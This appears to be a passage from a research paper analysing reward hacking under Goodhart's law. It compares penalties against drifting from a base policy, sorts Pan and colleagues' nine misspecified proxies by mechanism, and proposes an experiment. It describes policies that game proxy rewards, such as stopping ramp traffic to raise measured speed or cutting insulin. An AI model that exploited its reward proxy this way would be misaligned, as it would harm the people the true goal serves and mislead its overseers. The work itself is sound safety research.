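$$\chi^2 \le \frac{\Delta^2}{1-r^2},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the visit counts have moved. For $r=0.7$ and $\Delta=1$ the limit is 1.96, which means that the new policy visits its states and actions about three times as often, on average, as the base policy does. The later bound by Liu and colleagues gives the same limit. Both require that the new policy go nowhere the base policy never goes, and neither has a term for the type of error.

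The table compares two ways of staying close to the base policy, both using the $\chi^2$ penalty. Each entry is the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Similar actions | Similar visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
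| Language model | 16.37 | 16.94 | Same method |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty reduced the true reward below the base policy's in all five tasks. In the glucose task, the harmful policy gives only slightly less insulin at each step, so its actions are almost the same as the base policy's. But it visits states at very different rates, which is why penalising changes in those rates works better than penalising changes in actions. For a chatbot that writes one answer, the two penalties are equivalent.

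These proxies had different faults. One used speed instead of commute time, one left out a political cost, one gave a bonus for standing at a sprinkler, and one used a smaller reward model in place of a larger one. A single remedy aimed at unfamiliar states helped with all of them. This favours a common mechanism over a separate one for each fault, but none of the proxies was misweighted. Laidlaw and colleagues also report results for the best penalty strength, which designers could not find without knowing the true reward.

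### Reading the nine proxies

Pan and colleagues' nine proxies are the only set sorted by the three original types. They did not assign Goodhart mechanisms to the proxies, so the last column below is an interpretation. It labels a failure extremal if the system reached unusual conditions in which proxy and goal diverge, and causal if the system raised the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal.

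| Proxy | Error | Prediction | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, acceleration penalty too small | Misweighting | Regressional or mild extremal | Regressional at most |
| Traffic, lane-change penalty too small | Misweighting | Regressional or mild extremal | Sharp extremal |
| Traffic, speed replaces commute time | Substitution | Causal | Extremal |
| Traffic, speed counted only near the merge | Scope | Extremal | Causal |
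| COVID, health cost too small | Misweighting | Regressional or mild extremal | Regressional at most |
| COVID, political cost missing | Omission | Extremal | Extremal |
| Riverraid, smoothness weight too small | Misweighting | Regressional or mild extremal | Regressional at most as models grew, extremal with longer training |
| Riverraid, shooting penalty added | Substitution | Causal | No general failure, but a causal exploit by some agents |
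| Glucose, insulin cost missing | Omission | Extremal | Extremal |

For five of the nine proxy rewards, the true reward fell as models grew. The rule predicts the mechanism correctly for the two that omit political cost and insulin cost. It is partly right about lane changes, where the failure was extremal but not mild, and wrong about the other two. Always guessing "extremal", regardless of the type of error, would be right for four of the five.

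This comparison depends heavily on two debatable labels. When the system stopped cars on the ramp, average speed rose just as it would have if an accident had blocked the ramp in equally heavy traffic, so that failure looks extremal. But on a quiet day, the same average speed goes with short commutes. Compared with that case, the system raised speed without shortening commutes, so the failure looks causal. The second debatable label is "causal" for the proxy that counts speed only near the merge. It assumes that the system moved the delay out of the measured area, but Pan and colleagues don't describe the behaviour. If we swap both labels, the rule is right four times and partly right once, while always guessing "extremal" is still right four times.

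### Adversarial failures need another agent

The rule does not cover adversarial Goodhart because that mechanism requires a second agent with its own goal, which an error in a reward formula cannot create. Watch time has the same faults as a proxy whether or not video creators know it is being used, but only creators who know will change the length of their videos to exploit it.

An adversary can exploit any kind of gap, even noise. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's metric is $M_R = G_R + X$, and an agent with the goal $G_A$ moves first, selecting for $M_A = G_A \cdot X$. Suppose $X$ is luck in the scoring of grant applications and the agent wants money for its friends. It arranges for friends to apply where scoring is generous and strangers where it is harsh. When the regulator later picks the highest scores, more friends win because their applications were scored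 generously. Without the agent, the same noise would have caused only a regressional loss.

Krakovna and Kumar likewise conclude that adversarial effects can occur at any stage between the ideal reward and its implementation. To predict these effects, a designer needs to know who else has something to gain from the proxy and how much they can do.

### An experiment that could settle the question

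The existing evidence can't separate the effect of the type of error from the effects of the environment, the severity of the error or the method of optimisation. A better experiment would create every type of error in each of several simulated environments, using a fixed list of aims to define the types. Researchers would match the proxies for severity, for instance by STARC distance. They would then optimise each proxy in three ways, each at several strengths: selecting from a fixed pool of policies, training with a penalty for moving away from a base policy, and training without that penalty.

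They would also need to define the mechanisms by measurements chosen in advance:

1. A failure is regressional if the relationship between proxy and true reward under ordinary behaviour correctly predicts the loss.
2. It is extremal if that prediction fails, but cases with the same proxy score that arise without optimisation are just as bad.
3. It is causal if the optimised cases are worse than unoptimised ones with the same score in otherwise similar conditions.
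4. It is adversarial if it disappears when the researchers remove a second agent.

In the ramp example, the researchers would have to hold the amount of traffic constant to compare speeds under otherwise similar conditions. They would also have to create rare conditions deliberately, such as a blocked ramp, because ordinary behaviour might never produce them.

The rule would then have to predict the mechanism better than always guessing the same one, in environments not used to form the rule. If the constant guess is right half the time and the rule is right 70% of the time, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 50 failures. At the failure rate in the 2022 study, getting that many failures would require about 90 proxies, ten times as many as Pan and colleagues built.
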